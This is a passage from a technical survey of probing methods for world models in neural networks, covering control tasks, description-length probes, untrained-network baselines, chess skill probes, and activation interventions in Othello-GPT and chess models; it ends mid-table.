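| Labels shuffled within a position | Other sequences at that position | Only by using the label frequencies |
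| Invented flip rules | All the moves so far | Work out the invented board |

### Is it a mistake to limit the probe?

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score means that a representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". For the total information they want to estimate, the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$, any probe $q$ gives a lower limit:

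$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. The estimate is lower than the true value by exactly the amount that the probe's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available.

The argument is sound for that quantity, but it can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. To show that BERT's vectors contain the same information as the sentence, Pimentel and colleagues assume only that BERT never produces the same vector for two different contexts. They note that vectors drawn from a normal distribution would almost certainly meet this condition. An untrained Othello-GPT should meet it too, so a perfect probe could recover the whole board from a network with random weights.

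For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues doubt that probing is well grounded, and they call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Selectivity is a rough attempt to measure this ease by comparing how readily a probe learns real and random labels. Limiting the probe makes sense for measuring how accessible the board is, but not for measuring how much information the activations contain.

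Their own alternative, the word-only baseline, removes information from the representation and keeps the labels unchanged. BERT contained at most 12% more information about grammatical dependencies than this baseline. An equivalent for Othello would keep a record of who placed each disc but discard the order of the moves, which leads to Garg's placement floor. Conditional probing follows the same approach.

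*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent, provided the control is random. The placement floor is not random, so this doesn't make it interchangeable with a control task. The floor measures what a known part of the input predicts, while a control task measures what the probe can learn by itself.

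### A control task that depends on the network

The claim that only the probe can learn a control task has a more practical problem. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the usual probe with a trained prompt. They gave GPT-2 a sentence and one of its words, preceded by 200 trainable vectors. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained those vectors to make the model output the word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to each distinct word. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

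| Network | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained | Nonlinear | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Untrained | Prompt | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Untrained | Nonlinear | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Untrained | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

On the trained network, the prompt learned the random tags better than either ordinary probe, so it would be the least trustworthy of the three by selectivity. But on the untrained network, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which is right 12.6% of the time on the real task and 6.6% on the control. The prompt evidently could not memorise the random tags without trained weights, probably because its vectors influence every layer of GPT-2, so the trained network contributes to the memorising.

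The result shows that control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. It is a weaker objection to selectivity if selectivity is treated as a property of the probe and the representation together, as Hewitt and Liang do when they compare ELMo's layers. Selectivity remains useful for choosing between probes on the same network. When two networks differ in selectivity, researchers should also compare their task and control accuracies, because one network may simply make words easier to recognise.

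The scores for the untrained network may also be too low. The nonlinear probe reached only 47.9% on it, while Zhang and Bowman's probe, given all the training data, reached 93.8% on an untrained recurrent network. The architectures and datasets differ, but Li, Cotterell and Sachan also trained their probe for only one pass through the data. Longer probe training might have raised the untrained network's scores considerably. If so, the reported scores overstate the benefit of training the network.

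### Description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also consider the probe's effort, but they measure it by the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations are clearly related to the labels, a probe can learn the relation from a few examples, and most of the labels then take few bits to send.

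The online code works as follows. Suppose that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations.

1. They agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without using a probe. With $K$ possible labels, this costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, or 1.58 bits for a square in Othello.
3. Alice and Bob each train the probe on the labels sent so far. They end up with identical probes, so Alice never has to send the weights.
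4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.014 bits at 99% and 6.6 bits at 1%.
5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process with blocks that roughly double the data each time, until Bob has every label.

If the blocks are $B_1$ to $B_S$ and the first contains $n_1$ labels, the total cost in bits is

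$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_b$, and $x_j$ and $y_j$ are an activation and its label. A probe that needs many examples pays for its early mistakes, even if its final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's context-independent word vectors. Accuracies are in per cent and code lengths in thousands of bits.

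| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Sending the 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. In layer 1, the accuracies on real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to send. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so selectivity is negative, but the real tags still take fewer bits. The probe can eventually memorise a random tag for nearly every word in that layer, but it needs more examples to do this than to learn the real tags.

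The two corrections, selectivity and description length, rank ELMo's layers differently. Selectivity is higher for layer 2, but the code for the real tags is shorter in layer 1. The tags are therefore easier to read from layer 1 by description length, as they are by plain accuracy. The control code is longer in layer 2, which confirms that words are harder to recognise there.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they add. It produced the same pattern, with a small probe for the real tags and a large one for the random tags. They report that code length was stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a selective one.

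Voita and Titov make the same case about random networks. Accuracy barely favours trained representations over randomly initialised ones, and earlier researchers brought out the difference only by reducing the probe's training data. The online code includes these stages with little data automatically. Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results give a rough idea of the effect if we count errors instead of bits. Let a probe trained on 1% of the data label the next 9%, and a probe trained on 10% label the remaining 90%:

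$$\text{untrained: } 0.09 \times 25.5 + 0.90 \times 9.4 \approx 10.8, \qquad \text{trained: } 0.09 \times 5.2 + 0.90 \times 3.9 \approx 4.0$$

In this calculation, the probe on the untrained network makes 2.7 times as many errors as the probe on the trained one, compared with twice as many when both probes have all the data. The difference in real code lengths could be larger or smaller because code length also depends on how confident the probes are.

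Measuring description length still requires the other baselines. In the version of Othello where every disc keeps a colour fixed by its square, probes can read the board perfectly from a network with random weights, so an untrained network would probably give a short code too. The method also takes more computation, because the online code requires ten probes for each square in each layer, or 5,120 for a full board across all eight layers of Othello-GPT.

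Researchers could usefully combine the invented flip rules with this method by measuring four code lengths, one for each pairing of a real or invented board with a trained or untrained network. Information about who placed each disc would shorten all four. But if Othello-GPT learned to compute flips, the real board on the trained network should have a much shorter code than the other three.

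## How should the bar be set for hidden variables such as player skill, plans and beliefs?

The moves of a game determine the board but are only partial evidence of the players' skill, because a strong player can have a bad game and a weak one can get lucky. Even the best possible predictor of a hidden variable like skill would make mistakes from the same input, so the ceiling on probing accuracy is below 1.

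Suppose a network reads the tosses of a coin that lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and both types are equally common. The best guess of the coin's type is right 70% of the time after one toss, 78% after three and 84% after five. A probe that scores 78% after three tosses is therefore as accurate as possible, although the same score on an Othello board would be slightly below a baseline that uses placement alone.

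With real data, the ceiling on probe accuracy is usually unknown. The label may also be noisy; for example, a chess rating only estimates a player's skill. The input may contain surface cues that correlate with the label, so a probe can score well even if the network has not estimated the hidden variable.

### Player skill in chess

Karvonen's chess data included, for every game, the players' Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. A linear probe predicted white's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, since skill is hard to judge earlier in a game. The average error was 150 points on the trained network and 215 on an untrained one.

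The gap looks modest because most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a guess near the middle is rarely far off. Karvonen doesn't report the error of always guessing the middle. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on this range and half of them fall inside it, their standard deviation is about 260 points and that error would average roughly 207 points. If more than half fell inside it, the error would be smaller. The probe on the untrained network may have learned little more than the average rating.

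Karvonen therefore switched to two well-separated classes, players rated below 1550 and players rated above 2050. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Network | Trained | Untrained | Share of errors removed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% | 62% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% | 69% |

Comparing the two tasks supports the suspicion about the untrained network. If errors averaging 215 points followed the same bell curve at every rating, the probe would put at least 82% of these players on the correct side of 1800, the midpoint between the classes. Probes trained directly on the two classes were right only about 70% of the time. The rating probe probably kept its average error low by predicting middling ratings for everyone, which works badly for the players selected for the second task. For the trained network, the same calculation gives at least 91%,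 close to the accuracy Karvonen found.

The two-class task is better at showing that training matters, but its score of 90.5% applies only to clear cases, because it leaves out everyone rated between 1550 and 2050, most of the players. Moving the classes further apart would raise the accuracy without changing the network, so skill scores from studies with different cut-offs aren't comparable. Karvonen also doesn't report how common each class was, so it's unclear how much better 69.3% is than always guessing the larger class.

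Training removed 96% to 98% of the untrained networks' errors for the chess board, but only 62% to 69% for skill. This doesn't show that the networks represent skill less well, because the moves may not contain enough information to predict skill perfectly. If the moves allowed an accuracy of at most 95%, the 16-layer network would have closed 82% of the gap between the untrained score and that ceiling, or 93% if the ceiling were 92%.

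### Cues that correlate with skill

A chess record contains hints about skill that a classifier can use without judging any move. Stronger players may choose different openings, castle at different times or exchange pieces more often, and some of these differences affect how often particular characters occur. An untrained network preserves part of this information. A natural input floor would be a classifier that sees only counts of short runs of characters, like the classifiers that Garg trained on the wording of conversations. Karvonen doesn't report one, and it could score between the untrained and trained networks, or higher than both.

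Testing on a different data set can help show how much the cues depend on the original one. In Garg's analysis of user attributes, the classifier that saw only the wording was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy fell from at least 92% to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status, so some of the cues came from the writing style of the model that played the user. For chess, researchers could fit both the probe and the floor on some openings and test them on others. A probe that relied on the choice of opening should then lose much of its accuracy.

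In one test, Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games that started with 20 random moves as low skill. A skill estimate should do this after a string of terrible moves, but a detector of unfamiliar positions could do the same. Testing the probe on games in which strong players took over after the random moves would help to distinguish the two, provided it was applied long after the takeover.

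### Why does the untrained score rise with depth?

In Karvonen's untrained networks, the skill probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain. In the untrained Othello-GPT, by contrast, linear probes for the board became slightly less accurate with depth.

The difference may come from the targets. A probe for the board needs to pick out particular moves, and each random layer makes that harder. But skill may show in how often certain combinations of characters occur over the whole game. The first random layer mostly averages single characters, while later layers average the mixtures formed by earlier ones, so deeper activations could contain rough counts of combinations. Researchers could test this hypothesis by comparing the probes in each layer with classifiers that count longer and longer runs of characters.

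The 16-layer untrained network peaks 0.9 points below the 8-layer one, so the score doesn't keep rising with more layers. But Karvonen gives only one figure for each size, and the difference could come from the random initial weights.

Skill probes on the trained networks are most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill in parallel with the board and uses the estimate in its last layers to select a move. The location of the peak is weak evidence for this, because probe accuracy also rises across the layers of an untrained network. A fair baseline should therefore use the untrained network's best layer, as Karvonen's does, because an early layer would make the benefit of training look larger.

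### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Other targets sound hidden but are determined by the input. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, for human concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility. They took many of these concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin.

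AlphaZero's network receives the chess position as input, and a program can calculate each concept from that position. The ceiling is therefore 1, as it is for the Othello board. The baseline is how accurately a linear probe can predict a concept from the input alone. McGrath and colleagues measured this by fitting the same sparse linear probe to the input and to each of the network's 20 layers. The probe predicted many concepts more accurately from the layers, which indicates that the network computes something relevant to them. The predictions were still incomplete, so AlphaZero's representations don't match the human concepts exactly.

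This comparison cannot show anything for concepts that are easy to read from the input. For example, the input marks every square that holds a pawn of either side, so the difference in the number of pawns is a weighted sum of the input, and a linear probe on the input can predict it perfectly. A perfect score from a later layer would show only that the layer has kept the information.

A probe may also do better on a layer than on the input even without training. The input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384, and McGrath and colleagues note that even an untrained network gives the probe many more dimensions. They tracked the probes' accuracy during training, from the random initial weights onward. The architecture accounts for any advantage over the input at the start, so only an advantage that appears later can be attributed to training.

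As another control, they fitted probes to random numbers drawn for each position. They had removed duplicate positions, so no probe could predict these numbers on the test set. Like shuffled labels, this control can reveal a flaw in the data split but not how much the probe can memorise.

McGrath and colleagues took all their positions from one fixed set of human games. If they had used AlphaZero's own games from each stage of training, the mix of positions would have changed along with the network, and so would how hard each concept was to predict.

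### A falling score can come from the data

Garg shows how large that effect can be in an experiment where the ceiling is below 1 but known exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same question. In the simulation, each example contains 32 studies, and a transformer receives every study's estimated effect together with its sampling variance, a measure of how noisy the estimate is. The transformer has to predict the overall effect. The studies also differ for real, by an amount called the heterogeneity, $\tau^2$, which the transformer never sees. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the sampling variance of study $i$, the study should get the weight

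$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

If two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 1 and there is no heterogeneity ($\tau^2 = 0$), the more precise study should get ten times the weight of the other. With $\tau^2 = 0.5$, it should get only 2.5 times the weight. Good predictions therefore require an estimate of $\tau^2$, which the transformer can get only from the spread of the reported effects.

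The heterogeneity, $\tau^2$, can't be determined exactly from thirty-two studies. Garg calculated how probable each value of $\tau^2$ is given everything the transformer receives, and used this to find the largest share of the variance that any predictor could explain. The floor is 0 because the sampling variances alone contain no information about $\tau^2$.

Garg then tested the same transformers on smaller, noisier studies, where sampling noise typically made up 71% of a study's total variance, up from 31%. The table gives the results for the largest transformer.

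| Predicting $\tau^2$ | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 0 |
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The probe's score nearly halved on unfamiliar data, but the ceiling fell by almost the same proportion, so the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. The lower score is therefore not evidence that the representation broke down. The ceiling fell because noisier studies provide less information about the heterogeneity. If the overall effect were known, doubling a study's total variance would cut the information it provides about $\tau^2$ to a quarter.

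The transformer's predictions of the overall effect got worse too, with an error about 12 times as large. Compared with an ideal predictor given the true $\tau^2$, the transformer's error was 3% higher on the original data and about twice as high on the noisier data. Some of the wider gap is unavoidable because $\tau^2$ is harder to infer from the noisier data, but Garg didn't calculate the best predictions possible without the true $\tau^2$. The transformer may therefore have become worse at using its estimate of the heterogeneity, even though a probe could still read that estimate equally well.

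### Positions and velocities in latent world models

The reverse can happen as well, when the input keeps all its information and the representation gets worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, report examples of both. A latent world model compresses what an agent observes into a vector and learns to predict how the vector changes with each action. They studied three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated machines such as a cart that has to balance a pole. They trained nonlinear probes to read positions and velocities from the vectors, and expressed each probe's error as a percentage of a control error:

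$$\epsilon = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{average error of the probe}}{\text{average error of the control}}$$

As a control, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train a small network of the same design as the probe on the true physical state with shuffled targets, then measure its error on the real targets. The control can do little better than guess the average, so an error of 100% corresponds roughly to a constant guess.

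This puts degrees and metres per second on the same scale. All the world models also share one control for each quantity, so none can score better by doing worse on its own control, as GPT-2 did in the study by Liétard and colleagues. But the control involves no world model, so it cannot show what a probe could read from an untrained one.

The errors were mostly 0% to 7% for positions and 3% to 22% for velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider don't compare these figures with results from an untrained network. This omission matters most for positions, because an image directly shows where the cart and the pole are, and a random encoder might preserve that information well enough for a nonlinear probe. In Rayworld, which has two moving discs, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one unless a disc was hidden.

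Velocity shows the effect of missing information. With three video frames as input, the probe's error on the velocity of the cart and pole was about 11% for TD-MPC2 and 10% for LeWM. With a single frame, it rose to about 130% for both. A still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so a probe on any representation would have done badly. An error above 100% probably means that the probe had fitted noise. Supplying the true velocities alongside the single frame reduced the error to below 2%.

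In another experiment, the models received the full physical state after it had been scrambled with an exactly reversible function. The input still determined every position, so the ceiling stayed at 1. LeWM's position error was still about 0.5% with one layer of scrambling and more than 1.5% with two. Missing information can't explain the lower score. The model was less able to turn the scrambled input into a representation that the probe could read.

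### Beliefs and plans as targets

Researchers can sometimes avoid a ceiling below 1 by probing for a belief state, which is the probability of every possible hidden state given everything observed so far. In the example above, the tosses don't determine the type of the coin, but they do determine how probable each type is. After two heads and a tail, the coin that favours heads has a probability of exactly 70%. Because the observations determine the belief state, a probe for it has a ceiling of 1 even when a probe for the hidden state does not. Shai and colleagues (2024) study the geometry of belief states in transformers.

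The method requires knowing the process that generated the data. In the meta-analysis experiment, a probe could target the best estimate of $\tau^2$ instead of its true value. Nobody can calculate the exact belief about a chess player's skill, because that would require a complete model of how players of every strength choose their moves.

Beliefs also need a floor of their own. If $b$ is the probability that the coin favours heads, the next toss is heads with probability

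$$0.7b + 0.3(1-b) = 0.3 + 0.4b$$

A network that predicts the next toss correctly must therefore output a number from which we can calculate $b$ with simple arithmetic. Finding the belief in its activations would add nothing to what its predictions already show. Processes are more informative when two different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. A suitable baseline is a probe that takes only the network's predicted probabilities for the next symbol as input.

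A plan, meaning what a system will do later, can also be a well-defined label. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied look-ahead in a chess network, and Bush and colleagues (2025) studied planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. If neither the system nor the game involves chance, the starting point determines what the system will do, so researchers can get the label by letting it play on, and the accuracy ceiling is 100%. If the system samples its moves from a distribution, researchers can estimate the ceiling by restarting it many times from the same point. If it pushes a box left in 80 of 100 runs, no probe can predict that push with more than about 80% accuracy.

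The main difficulty with plans is setting the baseline, because many future moves are easy to guess from the current position. A box next to its target will probably end up there, and a piece that has just captured another is often captured in return. A probe on the raw observation or on an untrained network measures how well such patterns predict the moves, while a probe trained on shuffled plans would reflect only how common each move is.

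### Working with an unknown ceiling

For most hidden variables, researchers can neither calculate the belief nor replay the process, but they can still put limits on the ceiling. It is at most 1 and, apart from sampling error, at least the score of the best predictor anyone has fitted to the full input. If the floor is right and the probe beats it, using 1 as the ceiling underestimates the share of headroom recovered, and using the best predictor's score overestimates it.

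The second error can be large. Garg used a linear predictor to estimate the ceiling for $\tau^2$ on the original data and got 0.66, while the exact ceiling is 0.76. Using the linear estimate would raise the transformer's calculated share of the headroom recovered from 84% to 97%.

Papers can report results against both upper limits, perfect accuracy and the accuracy of the best classifier, instead of choosing one. Suppose that character counts predicted a chess player's skill class with 75% accuracy, and that the best classifier with access to the whole game reached 93%. The probe on Karvonen's 16-layer network, at 90.5%, would then have achieved between 62% and 86% of the possible improvement over character counts, depending on whether the limit is 100% or 93%.

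If researchers have to estimate the label from data, the predictor used for the ceiling must not be able to repeat that estimate. Garg faced this problem with scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, because the target depended on how much a gene's activity really varies from cell to cell, which nobody can observe directly. Garg therefore split the cells at random, estimated this variation from one half, and gave only the other half to scGPT and the predictors.

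The floor was the $R^2$ achieved using sequencing depth alone, a technical property of the measurement. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 in one data set, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 in another, where the floor was 0.13. Both ceilings were about 0.97, so scGPT recovered 57% of the range between floor and ceiling in the first data set and 52% in the second, a much smaller difference than between the raw scores.

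## Does a probe that beats its baselines show that the model uses the state?

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. In the untrained Othello-GPT, a linear probe can read much of the board, yet nearly all the predicted moves are illegal because the later layers haven't learned to use the information. This may also be true after training, since training rewards a network only for its predictions. A layer may keep a fact because the input supplied it, or because it is correlated with something the network needs.

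Researchers have to intervene on a model to detect information that it encodes but doesn't use. In amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021), they erase a property from a language model's activations and measure how the model's predictions change. In board games, they can also replace the encoded state with a different one.

### Flipping a disc inside Othello-GPT

Suppose black has opened with F4. White can now play D3, F3 or F5. If the disc on E5 were white instead of black, F5 would be illegal and the legal moves would be C3, D3, E3, F3 and G3. An intervention is meant to make the model predict these five moves by changing its activations, without changing the list of moves it is given.

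Nanda and colleagues do this with their linear probe for relative labels:

1. They take the probe's direction for "mine" on the chosen square, here E5, since white is the player to move.
2. They run the network on the original moves and add a multiple of this direction to the activation at each layer, $x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.
3. They take the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board (five in the example).
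4. They count the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it, and add the two numbers.

Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which provides no single direction to add to the activation. They instead changed the activation by several steps of gradient descent so that the probe would output the desired colour. After this edit, the network predicted legal moves even for boards that no legal game could reach.

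The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test positions. "No edit" is the null baseline, which scores the unedited network's predictions against the edited board.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient steps | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both lists contain $N$ moves, so every illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. The baseline of 2.72 therefore means about 1.4 wrong moves per position, while an error of 0.10 means one wrong move per 20 positions.

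The later layers respond to the "mine" direction as they would to a disc of that colour, which probe accuracy alone could not establish. The baseline involves no edit, and an equally large edit in a random direction would be a stricter comparison. But it's hard to see how a random edit could make the network predict the right new moves.

The edit works only if it covers enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information from earlier, unedited ones, or that the network may repair its computation after an edit. They also subtracted a direction that marks discs flipped by the latest move. This reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a much weaker effect than changing the colour directly.

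Othello-GPT probably has other ways to find legal moves. From about move 30, it often represents the correct list of moves at an earlier layer than it represents the whole board correctly, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the represented board in this half of the game still reduces the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board influences the predicted moves, but the network may not always need it.

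### Removing a chess piece and adding skill

Karvonen tested the chess models by deleting a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2. Karvonen removed the pawn from the true board, subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for C2 from the activations, and sampled five moves from the network. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Network | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
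|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | None | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Piece removed | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers | None | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | Piece removed | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The baseline of about 41% is low by design, because the unedited network often outputs moves for the missing piece. An edit that only stopped those moves would also raise the score. Comparing legality on the two boards gives better evidence. The edited 16-layer network's moves are legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the edited board than on the original one, so at least 6.6% of them are legal only on the edited board, such as a queen moving to the square that the pawn had occupied. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of the network's moves are legal only on that board.

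The edit also has side effects. On the edited board, 8% of the network's moves are illegal, compared with 0.1% for the unedited network on a real board. Removing the C2 pawn also made the probe's readout of the other pawns less distinct. Some of the probe's directions must overlap, because there are 832 of them (13 for each of 64 squares) and the activations have only 512 dimensions. Moving along one direction therefore changes what the probe reads along others.

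Karvonen edited player skill in a similar way, by adding a vector that points from low-skill to high-skill games. The 16-layer network played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, starting from boards scrambled by 20 random moves. Adding the vector raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. The improvements are stronger evidence that the skill estimate affects which moves the network chooses, because almost any damage to a network could make it play worse.

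### Do interventions need an untrained-network baseline?

Adding a probe's direction to an untrained Othello-GPT should achieve very little, because its later layers can't turn a board state into legal moves. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits can succeed even on networks with random weights if researchers train the edits themselves to produce the right output.

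They study causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a pen to" and should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm for this task finds which name is repeated, then outputs the other. To test whether the network does the same, researchers run it on two sentences and transform the activations with an invertible function, the alignment map. A fixed block of the transformed numbers stands for the algorithm's intermediate result. The researchers copy this block from one run into the other, reverse the transformation and let the network finish. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

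Researchers train the alignment map to make these swaps succeed. Sutter and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear maps on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although none could do the task. On the largest model, the most complex map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. In a second task, where a small network compares pairs of vectors, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random.

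Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

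The last assumption excludes untrained networks, so the theorem doesn't imply the 100% accuracy on random weights, which is an experimental finding. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map works on new inputs, but in the experiments the maps succeeded on held-out examples.

An unrestricted alignment map has the same weakness as an unrestricted probe, so an edit trained on the network's outputs needs an untrained-network baseline. This baseline is less urgent for the Othello and chess edits above, because their directions come from probes trained only to read the board. The researchers could have used the predicted moves to make only a few choices, such as the strength of the edit and the layers to change. Running the same edits on an untrained network would still be an easy check.

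### Deleting a direction does not delete the information

Flipping a disc tests whether a change in the representation changes the output. Researchers who want to know whether the network needs the representation often delete it instead. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Researchers who delete information from a network usually take a large drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows unless the deletion really removed the information, and that researchers can check this by fitting a new probe afterwards.

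Suppose a layer stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. If the later layers use the first copy, the network fails, and if they use the second, its output doesn't change. Since $y$ is still available in both cases, the result only shows which copy the later layers use.

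Jiang tested this on the small networks trained for parity, bracket depth and permutations. The five architectures included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, which updates a running state as it reads. Four training runs for each combination of task and architecture produced 60 networks. After the deletion, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. On bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, yet the new probe was as accurate as the old one. For parity and permutations, Jiang reports drops of at most 4.9%, but an appendix lists 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

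To remove more of the information, Jiang applied iterative nullspace projection, the erasure method used in amnesic probing. It deletes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or it reaches a limit on deleted directions. The null baseline deletes the same number of random directions. The table shows the share of above-chance task accuracy that two of the architectures lost, averaged over four training runs. Each activation has 128 dimensions.

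| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97 | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 32 | 56.4% | 3.2% |

The bracket-depth rows use 32 directions because deleting 100 random ones already removed 59% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy. Most of the networks clearly depend on directions that seemed unimportant after a single deletion.

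One of the four Mamba networks for parity is an exception. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the chance level of 50%, but the network performed as well as before. The network apparently did not use the parity that a linear probe could read from that layer, although it may also have encoded parity nonlinearly.

The erasure was often incomplete. On the parity transformers, a new probe still reached 65.6% accuracy on average after 96 deletions. The random baseline deletes the same number of directions but doesn't match how much the activations vary along them, so it may remove less information of any kind. A stricter baseline would match both, as Jiang did for single directions.

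The same method gave similar results on larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned for parity. Erasure removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while erasing random directions removed 2% and 1%. But the results varied widely between training runs, and only 4 of 16 networks at this scale reached chance before the limit of 256 directions.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the wrong layer for testing whether the model uses the state. On bracket depth, the probe on Mamba-130M was 99.0% accurate at the last of 24 layers, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's performance by only 0.7%. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46%. These figures come from single deletions, so they measure how sensitive each layer is to losing one direction but don't show where the model needs the information.

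### Chess models with accurate probes and illegal moves

Researchers can also test a world model through behaviour alone. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) argues that accuracy on single predictions is misleading because even a completely wrong model can score well. Vafa and colleagues compare whole sequences with the true rules and find that generative models fail this test. Their method requires a world with a finite number of states and a probability threshold for deciding which continuations a model accepts.

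In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid the threshold by searching for counterexamples. They call a model sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal prediction refutes soundness. They trained 24 chess models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six sets of games with four training objectives. An attacker then played legal moves as white against each model from 1,000 different ten-move openings.

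The table gives the percentage of games in which the attacker succeeded against each of two models trained only to predict the next token, one on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games. In the last column, the games open with 60 random moves instead of the usual openings.

| How the attacker chooses each move | Random games | Human games | Human games, random openings |
|---|---|---|---|
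| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
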